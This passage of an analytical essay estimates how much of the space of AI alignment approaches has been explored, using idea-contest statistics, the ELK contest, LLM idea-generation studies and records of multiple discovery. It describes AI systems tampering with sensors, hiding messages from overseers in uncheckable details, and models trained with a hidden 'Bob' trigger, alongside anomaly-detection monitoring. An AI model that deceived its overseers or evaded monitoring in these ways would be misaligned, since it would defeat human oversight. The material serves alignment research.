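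New Products II allows another check, because different students answered the same brief a year later. Students in both years proposed ideas about dirty dishes, alarm clocks, tangled cords and lost objects, in similar proportions. About 5% of the ideas in each year concerned the bathroom, for example. But many ideas in the first year were about bicycling, and almost none were in the second. A count based on the second year alone would have shown most categories as found, with little sign that bicycling was missing.

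### Whether rare ideas are better

Funders pay for new approaches hoping that some will be better than the known ones. Kornish and Ulrich tested whether unusual product ideas are better. Between 10 and 20 classmates scored each idea from 1 to 10, and Kornish and Ulrich ran ten regressions, two for each set of ideas, to compare the scores with the number of similar ideas in the same group. Ideas with more near-duplicates scored significantly higher in five of the ten, though one of these results was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Unusual ideas did not score significantly higher in any of them.

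The effect is small. In New Products II, where it was strongest, an idea with five similar ideas would score about 0.3 points more than an idea with none, while the standard deviation of the scores was 2.7. Its statistical significance is also probably overstated, because the regressions treat every rating as independent even though a dozen or more people rated the same idea.

Even so, the result counts against the earlier toy example's assumption that the seven rare approaches were twice as likely to work as the three popular ones. If all ten were equally likely to work, at 4% each, one more proposal from the first community would have a 0.28% chance of adding a workable approach instead of 0.56%.

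The result may not carry over to alignment, because the scores were classmates' judgements of how valuable, promising or appealing an idea seemed. Students annoyed by tangled cords would be likely to propose a cord organiser and also to rate one highly, and Kornish and Ulrich accept that such shared interests could explain the pattern. They also warn that the pattern might differ for ideas that start from a technology or a solution rather than a customer's need. Alignment researchers broadly agree on the need, so repetition among their proposals mostly reflects which solutions come to mind first. The regressions also don't measure how good the best rare approaches are, which a funder may care about more than the average.

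### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center's contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the closest thing in alignment to Kornish and Ulrich's data. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem using the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to keep thieves out. As in the human-feedback scheme described earlier, a predictor forecasts what the camera would show after an action, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must have represented the trick somehow, because it forecast the resulting video correctly, but a person watching the video can't see the trick.

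Christiano and his co-authors propose adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two very different reporters would answer those cases correctly. One, the "direct translator", translates the predictor's internal state into human terms. The other, the "human simulator", predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and the training examples contain no such cases. An ELK strategy is a way of training the reporter that produces the direct translator rather than the human simulator.

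The Alignment Research Center received the 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. About 90% of the proposals fell into the main families, and the organisers wrote that they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

The family with the most prizewinners rewards the reporter for being useful to a second AI. To stop the reporter from hiding information in its wording, entrants proposed stripping out the wording or requiring answers to be consistent with each other. The organisers replied with a harder counterexample, in which the reporter could describe a world that fits everything a person can check and encode its message in details that nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon.

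Another family of proposals requires the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a robber makes ten attempts to put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, moving faster each time, and only on the tenth does the screen go up too quickly for the camera to catch. Almost the same thing happens on the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator would report the diamond missing on the first nine and safe on the tenth. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

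A third family of proposals compresses the predictor's state before it is passed to the reporter. The compressed version should contain enough to answer questions about the vault, but too little to work out what a person would believe. The counterexample is that the most efficient compression might be a record of what a person would believe, including their mistakes. The organisers weren't sure a computer could carry out such a compression in practice, so this objection is less decisive than the one about sentences.

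### How far the entries converged

About 177 of the 197 entries (90%) fell into the main families. If each of these families contained at least two entries, at most about 20 entries were the only one in their family, so the Good-Turing estimate of coverage is at least about 90%. At least about nine in ten further entries from similar people answering the same prompt should therefore have fallen into a family already seen.

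The published list of winners doesn't fully confirm the premise. Its 29 listings fall under six strategies, and one person, Holden Karnofsky, appears under two of them:

| Strategy | Winners listed |
|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | 16 |
| Penalise dependence on too many parts of the predictor | 6 |
| Train a sequence of reporters | 3 |
| Compress the predictor's state | 2 |
| Require smooth answers | 1 |
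| Use the reporter to define changes to the predictor's state | 1 |

Two strategies have only one listed winner. Entries that didn't win may have used them too, but even if none did, coverage would fall by only one percentage point. The rounding in "about 90%" could change the estimate by as much. The Good-Turing estimate from the 29 listings alone is 93%, since two of them are singletons, but the list is incomplete and winners are not a random sample of entrants.

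The order of the entries supports the same conclusion. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the organisers had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people by mid-January. People who did well in that round appear in the final list under four of the six strategies. The other 167 entries produced winners under only two more. Some losing entries in the first round may have already used those two strategies, in which case the strategies appeared even earlier.

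The prize money is a further sign of convergence. The Alignment Research Center had offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either looked sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break, but no prize exceeded $20,000. The organisers still found unfamiliar perspectives, tricks and counterexamples among the entries. The largest award of the first round, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, the only winner listed under smooth answers. This differs from the pattern in the students' ratings, though one case can't show that rare proposals are better.

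These figures all use a coarse matching rule, which can give much higher coverage than a strict one. The students in New Products I had found an estimated 85% of general categories, but their coverage under the strict rule was only 15%. The ELK entries could likewise have covered most families while leaving most specific training procedures unproposed. Checking this would require the entries, but the organisers published summaries of the families instead.

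### How independent the entrants were

Kornish and Ulrich's students took the same course, but they didn't see a list of earlier ideas before submitting their own. ELK entrants worked from the organisers' technical report, which framed the problem as finding a property that separates the translator from the simulator, and all three families described above are attempts to find such a property. The contest announcement added that a solution would probably need to "open up the black box", with a training penalty or reward that depends on the model's internal structure, and many entrants proposed one.

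The organisers had also ruled out some ideas before the contest. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes four strategies, including installing extra sensors that the predictor isn't trained to predict. The human simulator could defeat this strategy by predicting what the extra sensors would show and then what a person would conclude from all the sensors. Entrants had to overcome these objections as well as the ones in the report. When several people sent in a similar idea, the organisers could post it with a counterexample, which later entrants also had to answer.

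The rule did not keep out all known ideas, since many entrants still suggested AI assistants, which the report had discussed. The rule could also have increased convergence, because people who must avoid the same list of objections may consider the same few approaches.

Some entrants had closer ties. Christiano and his co-authors thank Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky for discussions of the report, and both are among the 16 winners in the largest family. Karnofsky was on the centre's board, so he could not accept the $15,000 that his first-round proposals would have earned. One early prizewinner estimated that the winning idea would have been half as likely without a comment by Scott Viteri. The prizewinner suggested giving a quarter of the prize to Viteri, who later won $10,000 himself. Another participant remembered weekend retreats about ELK and people in Berkeley sharing strategies over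 lunch and dinner.

The contest's recruiting purpose narrowed the group of entrants further. The essay *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* says the contest was mostly meant to find researchers the centre might hire, so entrants had a reason to show they could think like the organisers. They also had little reason to submit several unrelated ideas, because the rules promised no separate prize for each.

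The 90% coverage estimate can't be corrected for all this. The two largest families hold 22 of the 29 listings, and the estimate depends on how many of the people listed there would have had the idea without the shared report and conversations. Coverage was high if each person found the idea separately, but if they effectively got both ideas from the report, the 22 listings are closer to two observations. Eriksson's method of treating related finds as one batch would not help much, since everyone who read the report might belong to the same batch.

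A better test would be to give the diamond problem to two groups, one with the full report and one with only the description of the vault. If the second group produced the same families, the convergence would be much stronger evidence about the space of ELK strategies. The 90% figure applies to people who had read the report and worked on the problem for a few weeks.

### The approach that came afterwards

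The centre's later work gives a partial check. Nine months after the contest closed, Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) described a different way to protect the diamond, which he had developed with Mark Xu. Researchers start with cases where the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal calculations produce its forecast of that image. They then check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast for a new plan. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture is unchanged but the usual explanation no longer applies, so the system can flag the plan.

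The explanation can't be a full mathematical proof, because nobody expects to prove much about a large neural network. The Alignment Research Center has instead tried to formalise heuristic arguments, which give a reasonable estimate and can be revised when someone points out a missing fact. It came to describe formalising the presumption of independence, one problem in this area, as central to its approach to ELK. Filan (2023), who interviewed Xu about the work, explains that a theory of heuristic arguments might define a "mechanistic anomaly" mathematically.

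None of the six strategies with listed winners matches this description. They all try to train an honest reporter, whereas anomaly detection can flag a suspicious plan without one. Anomaly detection would also count as new under the contest's rule, which was that a new proposal had to need a new counterexample, because hiding messages in a reporter's answers would not defeat it. However, Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

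Later experiments also treat anomaly detection as a separate method. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They tested simple probes, which read the correct answer from a model's internal activity, and separately tested an anomaly detector. The detector scored 94% at distinguishing truthful from untruthful behaviour, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a 2025 study, tried many more detectors and found high accuracy only on some tasks.

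Under a coarser matching rule, such as "uses the predictor's internal workings to reveal tampering", anomaly detection would match most of the contest's families. An unpublished entry may also have resembled it, since about 10% of the entries fell outside the main families. Its appearance is also consistent with 90% coverage, which still allows one further entry in ten to be new. Christiano and Xu also developed ideas under different conditions from the entrants, because they had worked on ELK before the contest and continued for months after it. The contest measured what its entrants were likely to propose next, which turned out to be a poor guide to what the organisers would pursue by the end of the year.

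## Language models as idea generators

A language model can answer the same prompt thousands of times cheaply, and its answers suit the ecologists' formulas better than human proposals do. The model doesn't change during sampling, so the population is closed. If every request starts a fresh conversation, the model can't copy or avoid its earlier answers. The accumulation curve should be smooth, and an experimenter can extend it until it levels off or is clearly still rising.

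Contest entrants differ in what they have read and worked on, but ten thousand samples may all come from one model and one prompt. In that case, a plateau in new ideas shows only that the model has run out of answers to that prompt.

### Four thousand ideas per topic

The best-known measurement comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that is now two years old, to propose new ways of prompting language models. The model generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, including safety, factuality and coding. Every prompt included six example ideas, ten papers drawn at random from a list of relevant ones, and the titles of all earlier ideas with an instruction to avoid repeating them.

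To find duplicates, Si and colleagues used a small second model to turn each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8, a threshold they had chosen by looking at pairs of ideas. About 200 of each set of 4,000 ideas (5%) remained after duplicates were removed. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the accumulation curve levelled off.

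A matching rule that compares each idea with every earlier one can produce a plateau by itself. Suppose all 4,000 ideas were really different, but any two had a 0.5% chance of scoring above 0.8 because they shared a topic and a format. The 101st idea would then have a 61% chance of passing as new, and the 1,001st less than a 1% chance. About 200 ideas would pass in total, the same number that Si and colleagues found. Kornish and Ulrich's equation from the student idea contests also gives an estimated total of about 200 from these figures, but the matching rule could make the model appear to have run out of new ideas when it had not.

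Many of the duplicates were probably real, since language models repeat themselves. But a false-match rate of 0.5% is easy to miss when inspecting pairs by eye, and it matters more as the list grows. A simple check would be to have people compare a random sample of the late ideas that the rule rejected with their closest earlier matches.

### How far prompting moves the plateau

The point at which new ideas plateau may depend on the prompt as well as the model. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) compared 35 prompts for generating product ideas with GPT-4, using Kornish and Ulrich's method to estimate the total number of unique ideas available. The estimate was about 3,700 for the basic prompt and about 4,700, or 27% more, for chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model work in several distinct steps. In one such prompt, the model lists short titles, revises them to be bolder and more different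 from each other, and then writes the descriptions.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent study, found a smaller effect on shorter lists. It measured how many new categories each additional idea added. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the average from 1.02 to 1.11 (one idea could evidently add more than one category). When the model played ordinary people, the average was 0.88, and chain-of-thought prompting did not raise it significantly.

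Personas seem to widen the range of ideas when they differ from each other. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) used ten personas with different cultural backgrounds and ways of telling stories to generate plot ideas. Ideas from the same persona resembled one another, but the ten personas together covered a wider range. The point where an accumulation curve levels off for one persona is therefore weak evidence of where it would level off for all ten.

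The plateau that Si and colleagues found occurred even though the ten papers in the prompt kept changing. Generating more ideas with an unchanged process also brings only small gains in coverage. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured the distance (one minus cosine similarity) from each of 200 human product ideas to the nearest idea generated by GPT-4o. Increasing the number of model ideas from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average distance from 0.546 to 0.478, a drop of about 12%, and the largest distance from 0.762 to 0.711, a drop of about 7%. To judge how poor that coverage is, we'd need to know how close another 1,000 human ideas would have come.

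### Whether different companies' models converge

Models from different companies may also produce overlapping outputs, which would limit how much using several of them broadens the process. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested many models on 100 open-ended requests and reported that individual models repeated themselves. It also reported that models from different families gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long runs of identical words.

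*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined those results and found a problem with the baseline. The original paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. In the re-analysis, 20–32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request still passed the original paper's similarity threshold of 0.8. Pairs from the original data passed two to three times as often, but the re-analysis does not settle whether this reflects real convergence beyond the shared request, as it may. It does show that prompting reliably increases measured diversity.

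The 20–32% rate of accidental matches can't apply to Si and colleagues' ideas, although they also used a threshold of 0.8. If even 20% of pairs of different ideas had matched by accident, only about five ideas per topic would have survived deduplication. A threshold therefore has to be checked separately for each embedding model and each kind of text.

Evidence that doesn't rely on a similarity threshold suggests that language models' research ideas converge. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reconstructed the research context that seemed to precede each of a set of published papers, had language models propose an idea from that context, and compared it with the paper's idea. The models' ideas fell into a much narrower range of types than the papers' ideas. A disproportionate share were proposals to link, reconcile or unify existing work, and this held across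 model families and scientific fields. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because each model wrote ideas for many papers while each paper had different human authors. Still, if models from different companies favour the same types of idea, a Lincoln-Petersen estimate from two models' lists will be too low, as it is for two people who have done the same introductory reading.

### Copies that look new

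An idea from a language model can be new to the sample but already exist in earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched one to one, or borrowed significantly from it. These documents did not acknowledge their sources and had passed automated plagiarism checks.

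The experts' instructions probably made a large difference to the results. Si and colleagues had 79 researchers review human and model ideas without knowing which were which, and the reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel on average. Gupta and Pruthi asked their experts to look for a source for each idea instead of judging the idea by itself. Both results can be true, because a reviewer who hasn't read the source will think a paraphrase is original.

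Anyone counting alignment approaches has to check each apparently new idea from a model against the literature as well as the rest of the sample. If the idea matches published work, it is also hard to treat the match as a rediscovery. Two researchers who have never met proposing the same idea is some evidence that the idea is easy to reach from what people already know, but a model that proposes a published idea may be repeating its training data.

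### Anthropic's automated researchers

In two Anthropic studies from 2026, models tested their alignment ideas as well as proposing them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's imperfect labels. This imitates people supervising AI systems that outperform them. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong model. Within five days the agents reached 0.97 on one dataset, compared with 0.23 for two of the researchers, who had spent a week tuning four earlier methods.

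Another Claude model sorted every idea into one of eleven families, and the researchers tracked variety using Shannon entropy, which is zero when all ideas are in one family and highest when they are spread evenly. When all nine agents had the same starting instructions, they soon converged on a few families, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. When each agent started with a different broad direction, their ideas stayed varied and the final score was higher.

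Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. This pool was heavily skewed towards self-training too, and further sampling, checking and debate among models reduced the skew but didn't remove it. This suggests that the agents' convergence was not only a response to their scores. The result comes from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale, but it is the closest evidence here to a plain sample of a model's alignment ideas.

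The second study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models:

- sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief)
- complying with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data)
- power seeking
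- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first wrote a survey of the literature. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up as a short paper, and submit its code to a monitor that rejected banned shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the score on a forum that all five could read. The score combined three to five safety tests, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

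The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

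The study found much repetition among its 1,601 methods. One kind of training dominated the methods for each failure, though the kind differed between failures. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents changed their main method partway through, when another began to score better.

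Chen and colleagues also tested whether starting from human ideas would keep the search broad. On jailbreaks, they gave some teams one human idea to share and others five different ideas, one per agent. The five-idea teams started with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy out of a maximum of 3, compared with 1.5 for the teams sharing one idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run all teams were near 0.4 bits, which means roughly ten of every eleven methods belonged to the same family. The agents were free to abandon their starting ideas, which may be why different starting points had less effect than in April.

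A stricter instruction changed what the agents proposed. In two extra runs, a model with web search scored each proposal for how surprising it was, and only those above 60 out of 100 went on to training. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, while human ideas scored 36 and 41. The more novel methods did at least as well on the scored tests. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

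This repetition is weak evidence that few approaches exist. The agents could see what was already working and had good reason to refine it, and 30 minutes on one GPU left little time or compute for reinforcement learning. The method families came from the existing literature, so the entropy figures would not have shown a new one. The tasks were also narrow. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, and both versions contrast these with problems that are hard to score, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

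### Testing a model on approaches published later

None of these measurements shows what lies beyond a model's plateau. One way to find out is to test whether a model with a known training cutoff can produce approaches that people published after that date.

An experimenter would choose a problem, such as ELK, and use a written matching rule to list the approaches to it that appeared after the cutoff. The model would receive only a description of the problem written before the cutoff and would have no web access. It would generate ideas until the accumulation curve flattened, and judges would then check which of the listed approaches appeared among its ideas. The judges' list should also include some invented approaches that nobody has published, without labeling them as invented, because a large set of vague ideas will seem to match almost anything.

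Suppose the model's estimated sample coverage reached 98%, but its ideas included only 10 of 40 later approaches. The test would reveal a gap that the Good-Turing estimate can't show.

In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on 643 recent papers in machine learning, medicine and four natural sciences. They gave seven current models the titles and abstracts of each paper's references, limited to those published before the paper itself. Each model proposed five hypotheses, and other models judged whether any matched the paper's main idea. Depending on the model and field, 3.4–15.0% of the hypotheses matched. Machine learning was the hardest field, with no model above 8.2%. Over five attempts, the best model in each field matched about 55% of the papers at least once, though only 39% in machine learning.

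Combining models mostly found more versions of ideas that a single model could already recover. In one setup, four models produced 20 hypotheses, reviewed each other's work and chose five through a tournament. The share of matching hypotheses rose from 14.6% to 35.6%, but the share of papers with at least one match rose only from 55.1% to 57.1%.

The test also gave the models hints beyond the problem itself. Authors choose their references after they have had the idea, so a bibliography contains clues to it. Earlier tests gave similar help. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), for example, gave GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, a chemistry question and a pool of up to 3,000 papers to search for inspiration. Chen, Fei and colleagues also have not reported whether human experts would agree with the models' judgements of what counts as a match.

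The largest threat to any such test is leakage, where the answer is already in the model's training data. Chen, Fei and colleagues looked separately at 236 papers that became public after 22 March 2026, the latest training cutoff among their models. The best single-model result on these papers was 12.4%, compared with nearly 15% on the full set, so leakage doesn't fully explain the results. However, that cutoff is an estimate based on a model's release date, and an idea can circulate in talks and drafts before its paper appears. This would be a particular problem in alignment, where researchers often publish rough versions of their ideas as essays first. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach that followed the ELK contest, has been public since 2022, so current models can't be fairly tested on it.

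It is safer to store the model's ideas first and compare them with later work. In July 2024, Si and colleagues saved model-generated ideas on 23 topics from a conference's call for papers so that they could later measure the overlap with the papers it accepted. Someone could do the same for alignment now and check the stored ideas against new proposals each year.

A model's failure to generate an approach would be less informative than its success. If none of 1,000 independent samples contains a given approach, we can be about 95% confident that the model produces it less than 0.3% of the time with that prompt. The approach might still appear after 10,000 samples, or after a small change to the prompt. The model may also have generated an incomplete version of it. In a related test, *ResearchBench* (2025) found that 52% of models' faulty hypotheses left out key elements of the material supplied.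 Of the errors in choosing papers for inspiration, 23% involved useful work from other disciplines that used different terms. The latter errors matter more here because they suggest that models may be weakest at finding the approaches that people outside alignment would bring.

Without leakage, a high recovery rate would show that the model can generate much of what people will soon propose. Its ideas that match nothing published would then deserve a closer look. The rate would still provide no direct evidence about approaches that neither people nor the model had found, because the test can only include approaches that somebody eventually published.

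## Independent rediscovery in the record of science

If researchers who have never read each other's work keep arriving at the same ideas, there may be few ideas within their reach. The rediscovery rate, the share of proposals that unknowingly repeat an earlier one, therefore looks like a natural indicator of how much of a space people have explored. Measurements of something close to it in established sciences and in technology range from 0.02% to more than 50%.

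### Lists of multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Well-known cases include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), evolution by natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) and wrote that the history of science records thousands of them. He thought they suggested that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators work on the problem. This idea is itself a multiple, since people had been rediscovering it for centuries. Merton's partial list of those who had noticed multiples includes Macaulay, Engels and Einstein.

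Merton went further and argued that multiples are the rule. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, Merton thought that a discovery with a single discoverer was one that others would also have made if someone had not published first. He argued this partly on the grounds that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which would make little sense if nobody else was likely to find the same thing. If Merton was right, most alignment approaches that nobody has proposed are ones that researchers are not yet in a position to find, rather than ones that everybody has overlooked.

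A list of parallel discoveries can't show how common they are unless we also know the total number of discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas searched biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel case they could find between 1420 and 1901, according to Kelly's *Convergence* (2010). They did not count the discoveries that only one person had made, so their list would look the same whether it came from 300 discoveries or 300,000. Their criteria for a match were also loose. For example, they credited six men with applying electricity to the railway, but the six may not have had the same machine in mind.

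### Estimating the discoveries nobody made

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a model that can estimate what such a list leaves out. Imagine a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach up and take hold of one at random. On average, about 368 apples end up in nobody's hand, 368 in one person's, 184 in two people's and 61 in three people's. In general, if a potential discovery has μ discoverers on average, the chance that exactly k people make it follows the Poisson distribution:

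P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ)/k!

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compared this model with the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199* that the model accounted for almost all the variation in how many cases had two discoverers, three, and so on. He concluded that lists of multiples probably omit many cases, especially those with few discoverers, and that a large proportion of potential discoveries are never made. In a later test on 579 multiples, chance explained the pattern better than individual genius or the spirit of the times.

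Merton's own data show how the estimate works. Stein notes that by 1961 Merton had assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3, so μ is about 0.85, which determines the rest of the distribution. The second column below gives the results if Merton missed half of the doubles.

| Number of discoverers | Discoveries, if the list is complete | Discoveries, if half the doubles are missing |
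|---|---|---|
| None | 490 (43%) | 3,920 (65%) |
| One | 419 (36%) | 1,675 (28%) |
| Two | 179 (16%) | 358 (6%) |
| Three | 51 (4%) | 51 (1%) |
| Four or more | 13 (1%) | 6 (0.1%) |

On either assumption, a large share of possible discoveries remains unmade, which is hard to reconcile with Merton's view that discoveries are almost inevitable. But twice as many doubles would make the estimated number of unmade discoveries eight times as large, and nobody knows how many doubles historians have missed.

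The calculation is related to Chao1, a formula for estimating the number of unseen species, which gives exactly the number of unmade discoveries under the Poisson model. Chao1 uses the number of singletons, or species observed only once. Ecologists can count these, but a list of multiples excludes discoveries made only once, so their number has to be estimated from the model. The model also assumes that all discoveries are equally likely. It predicts 13 cases with four or more discoverers, but Merton's list contains 34, so some discoveries were probably much easier to make than others. Historians may also have searched harder for rival claims to famous discoveries.

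### Rates with a denominator

Several researchers have since started from a whole population of projects, papers or patents. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery* reviews the main attempts. They include a 1966 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, a study of new vocabulary by Painter and colleagues, Michaël Bikard's study of papers that others cite together, and a count of patent disputes by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds. The most detailed is Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), which studies teams racing to work out the shapes of proteins.

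| Study | What counted as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom: 1,947 academics | The scientist's own judgement | 1.2% already anticipated on their current project |
| Hill and Stein: 67,297 projects, 1999–2017 | Proteins at least 50% alike in their sequence of amino acids | 2.9% of projects scooped late in the work |
| Painter and colleagues: evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two papers introducing the same technical word in the same year | 197 of 3,488 new words (5.6%) |
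| Bikard: 29.3 million biomedical papers | Two papers that others often cite side by side | 10,927 pairs (0.04%) |
| Ganguli and colleagues: US patents, 1998–2014 | A ruling on who invented first | 1,329 rulings against 6.3 million applications (0.02%) |

Hagstrom asked mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had published their results first. Clancy estimates that scientists have about a 2.5% chance of being beaten on a given project, assuming that respondents were on average halfway through their current projects. That may be too low, since scientists who had given up a project after being beaten would no longer count it as current. In the same survey, 63% said that someone had beaten them at least once in their careers. At 2.5% per project, a scientist would need nearly 40 projects to have a 63% chance of being beaten at least once. Respondents may also have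 used a looser standard for what counted as the same result when looking back over their careers.

Hill and Stein did not have to rely on memory because journals require structural biologists to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the structure confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. If a second team deposits the same protein before the first team's structure becomes public, neither can have copied the finished result. The study found 1,611 such races, involving about 5% of all projects. Among projects most like those bound for a top journal, rivals scooped 8.1%. In Hill and Stein's survey, the scientists guessed 27%.

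The 2.9% covers only these last few months. Hill and Stein also identified 1,778 teams that had collected X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's result appeared. Including them would raise the share of scooped projects to about 5%, but that figure would still omit teams that gave up before depositing anything.

Painter and colleagues' 5.6% probably overstates independent discovery, because the same author may have used a new word in two papers. Clancy guesses that the true figure is closer to 2–3%. The study also excluded words that nobody used again, which might have had a lower rate of independent discovery.

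Bikard's method has the opposite problem. It counts a pair of papers only if each has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full. Nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers are eligible. If one in ten were, there would be about 0.4 pairs per hundred eligible papers, and if one in a hundred were, 3.7. The method also depends on how scientists share credit, as Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge. Journals sometimes print rival papers next to each other, and later authors cite both, but the patent system has no similar custom. Hill and Stein point out that the method misses any discovery for which one team failed to publish or received few citations.

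The patent figure comes from rulings in American patent disputes called "interferences". Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office could open an interference to decide between them. Clancy counts every ruling as a case of simultaneous invention, including the 3.5% in which the office found no real conflict, and still gets only 0.02%. But an interference requires both inventors to have applied, so these records omit anyone who abandoned the work after seeing a rival's patent.

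### Why famous inventions give a different answer

The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that almost all of them were invented by different people at the same or nearly the same time. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention*, Brian Potter took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other inventors of each. He found more than one plausible effort for 105 (55%) and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%).

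Potter's matching rule explains part of the gap between his figures and the patent rate. He counted a rival's written description if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. The transistor qualifies because the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, probably without building one. Potter excluded copies where he could identify them, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanizing rubber, which Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

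Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of inventions. Important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams solved independently also received more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17 for papers on proteins with a single discoverer.

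An alignment approach that many people consider promising is therefore likely to have several independent proposers, while an obscure one may have none, so a count of rediscoveries mostly reflects the widely favored approaches. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter's list includes some such inventions and still has a high rate of multiple discovery, but he calls this weak evidence because he did not separate them from the rest.

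### How long an abandoned idea stays lost

Clancy uses the scooping rates to estimate roughly how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if the person working on it stops. Suppose a project takes a year, and the chance that somebody else publishes the same idea in that year is 2–3%. If that yearly chance stays the same after the first person gives up, the probability that nobody has published the idea 20 years later is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54–67%. If the project takes two years and the 2–3% applies to the whole period, the probability is 74–82%.

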